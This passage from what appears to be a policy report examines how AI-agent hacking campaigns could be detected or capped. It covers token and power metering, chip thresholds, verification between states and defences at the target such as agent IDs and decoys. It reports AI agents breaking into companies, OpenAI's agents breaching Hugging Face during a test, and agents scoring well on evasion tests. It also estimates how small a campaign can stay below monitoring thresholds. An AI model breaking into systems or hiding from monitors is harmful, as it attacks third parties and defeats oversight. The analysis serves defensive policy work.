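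The inference checks can show that an operator told the truth about which model ran and what it produced. In Cairn's case, an honest operator would have reported that a customer ran about 55 agents on an ordinary model for three weeks, and the replayed answers, hashes and power draw would all have been consistent with that report. Someone would have had to read the prompts or hear from the shops to discover that the agents were breaking into them.

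### The smallest campaign a meter could catch

Cankaya and colleagues describe a large data centre with 200,000 GPUs, each producing 2,000 tokens a second, or about 35 trillion tokens a day in total. At the prices AISI used, the $5,000 that Satter reports for the Cairn campaign would buy about 6 billion tokens on Claude Opus or 420 billion on DeepSeek V4-Pro. The higher figure may be closer, because Fadda (2026) reports in *Dentro Cairn* that the names of some agents suggest a cheap DeepSeek model running in software compatible with Claude Code, though the names don't prove it.

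The data centre would produce 6 billion tokens in 15 seconds and 420 billion in less than 18 minutes. The campaign lasted three weeks, so it would have accounted for at most 0.06% of the centre's output over that time. The true share would be lower, because the campaign's total includes text that the agents reread, while the data centre's figure counts only text that the models write.

The campaign's estimated 55 agents would have needed between nine and 55 GPUs, depending on whether each GPU could run six agents or one. The table shows how many campaigns of that size would fit below three possible detection limits. The two power figures are only a rough guide because they apply results from A100 chips to the whole 200,000-GPU data centre.

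| Method | Use that could escape notice | Cairn-sized campaigns that would fit |
|---|---|---|
| A chip threshold like the one in the US rule on remote access | 760 GPUs | 14 to 84 |
| Power meter, with every restriction on the operator | 11,800 GPUs | 215 to 1,300 |
| Power meter alone | 82,000 GPUs | 1,500 to 9,100 |

By counting tokens, an AI company could detect a campaign of six agents if the operator used one account, but it would also flag every programmer with six busy coding agents. Meters elsewhere would be far less sensitive, and the smallest campaign they could catch would need hundreds or thousands of chips.

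A cap could therefore restrict very large operations. The one-day surge described earlier would need about 2,100 GPUs, well above the US threshold. But a cap wouldn't stop smaller campaigns, even if there were many of them. A thousand operators on Cairn's scale would spend $5 million in total and, if they found equally weak targets, breach more than 100,000 companies. None of them would exceed a limit of 760 chips, because the limit would apply to each operator separately.

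### An agreement between states

States are the actors most likely to run very large campaigns, but a meter used to check an agreement between them could miss such a campaign. The illustrative $100 million campaign described earlier needs 7,000 GPUs, which is 3.5% of the data centre in Cankaya and colleagues' example. That is less than the 5.9% that even the most favourable power check could miss. If each GPU ran one agent instead of six, the campaign would take up 21% of the data centre, which that check could detect but an ordinary power meter could miss.

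A state might not need to hide the computation used for a hacking campaign. It could declare the work as government inference and refuse to show anyone the prompts. The other side could respond by demanding a cap on total inference, but a cap low enough to prevent a 7,000-GPU campaign would also stop most of the country's ordinary use of AI. An agreement could plausibly limit how much inference each country runs, but it would be much harder to confirm that none of it was for hacking.

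Inspectors would also have to look for data centres that a state hadn't declared. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests satellite and infrared images, records from companies that supply data centres, and checks for hidden rooms during construction. Some of these methods come from nuclear inspections. But Cankaya and colleagues note that computing power has many more ordinary uses than nuclear material, so finding chips is weaker evidence of a violation. The methods should work better for a site with 200,000 chips than for one with 7,000.

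False alarms would be another burden. Kimpson compares an alarm to an anomaly under nuclear safeguards, which starts an inquiry but doesn't prove a violation. If every chip in the 200,000-GPU data centre set off one false alarm every 8.8 hours, as in Kimpson's test, inspectors would face about 545,000 a day. The test was too short to measure the rate precisely, and a better system could combine signals from many chips, but the rate would still have to be far lower.

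An agreement would also need to cover what AI companies do with their own models. Ord points out that the EU's threshold triggers oversight only when a company places a model on the EU market. A company could improve its best model and use it internally without outsiders knowing. Counting customers' tokens would not capture this internal use. No customer was involved when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test in July.

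A meter at the data centre would count internal use, but most internal use is ordinary research, and some is testing of how well models can hack. A narrower rule could cover only internal agents that can reach the internet. The network device that Cankaya and colleagues propose would help enforce it by recording the connections that any attack on an outside company has to use. These records would provide evidence afterwards but wouldn't stop the attack. Ord also recommends that companies disclose what their current models can do and how they plan to improve them, so governments would know which companies' internal use matters most.

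### Looking for attacks at the target

The organisation under attack knows whether it gave permission, which no meter can show. Detection at the target works the same way whether the attacker uses a stolen account, a home computer or a government data centre. Mittelsteadt and colleagues adopt an earlier framework that divides the defence against hacking agents into four parts: delaying the spread of dangerous tools, defending likely targets, detecting attacks and disrupting them. They argue that detection deserves priority because much of the rest depends on it.

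An attacker who has to get through several barriers gives the defender several chances to detect the attack. Suppose an agent has a 20% chance of passing each of five barriers on any try, and it keeps trying until it gets through all five or the defenders notice a failed try and remove it. If they notice 2% of failed tries, the agent gets through all five barriers 68% of the time, but if they notice 10%, it gets through only 19% of the time. Mittelsteadt and colleagues cite modelling that also shows small improvements in detection can sharply reduce an attacker's chance of success.

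In the harm formula, better detection lowers *p*, the chance of success against each protected target, so it reduces harm from a thousand small campaigns as well as from one large one, which a cap on each operator's computing cannot do.

Several of the report's proposals would help defenders recognise agents. An agent ID is a lasting digital credential that shows who runs an agent, which model it uses and what it is allowed to do. A registry would let others check these details. Most criminals who run their own models won't give their agents IDs, but once enough legitimate agents have them, defenders could pay more attention to traffic without one. The report suggests starting with hospitals, banks and other critical infrastructure, which are large enough to make their suppliers adopt the system.

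Decoy systems are more developed, and GreyNoise has already used its decoys to study the PaperCut campaign. Ordinary users have little reason to touch a decoy, so activity there is a strong warning sign. Mittelsteadt and colleagues want decoys designed to attract AI agents and record how they behave. They also propose AI tools to sort the growing number of alerts, a standard format for reporting attacks by agents, and an exchange where AI companies, cloud providers and others could pool their observations. The exchange would address the problem of divided campaigns, but companies would have to share sensitive information.

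Attacks by agents may get harder to detect. The NCSC found the agents in that autumn's attacks conspicuous, but Mittelsteadt and colleagues expect agents to rewrite their code, vary their behaviour and blend in with the legitimate agents that companies use. They say researchers know almost nothing yet about how to recognise such attacks. Researchers' knowledge may be improving as more cases come to light, but GPT-6 Astra scored 52% on Irregular's evasion tests, which suggests agents are already moderately good at hiding.

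Speed is also a problem. The PaperCut operator broke into 11 organisations in 26 seconds, too fast for a person to respond. An alert at the end of the first hour could at best have helped the 317 identified organisations that the agents breached later. Those organisations had not installed an emergency fix that was already several days old, so many might have missed the alert as well.

Small organisations without security staff would gain the least from better detection, and the Cairn campaign suggests they are easy targets. But a hospital that improves its own detection gets some protection immediately, even if no other organisation does. A limit on computing protects the hospital only if the attacker's supplier takes part.
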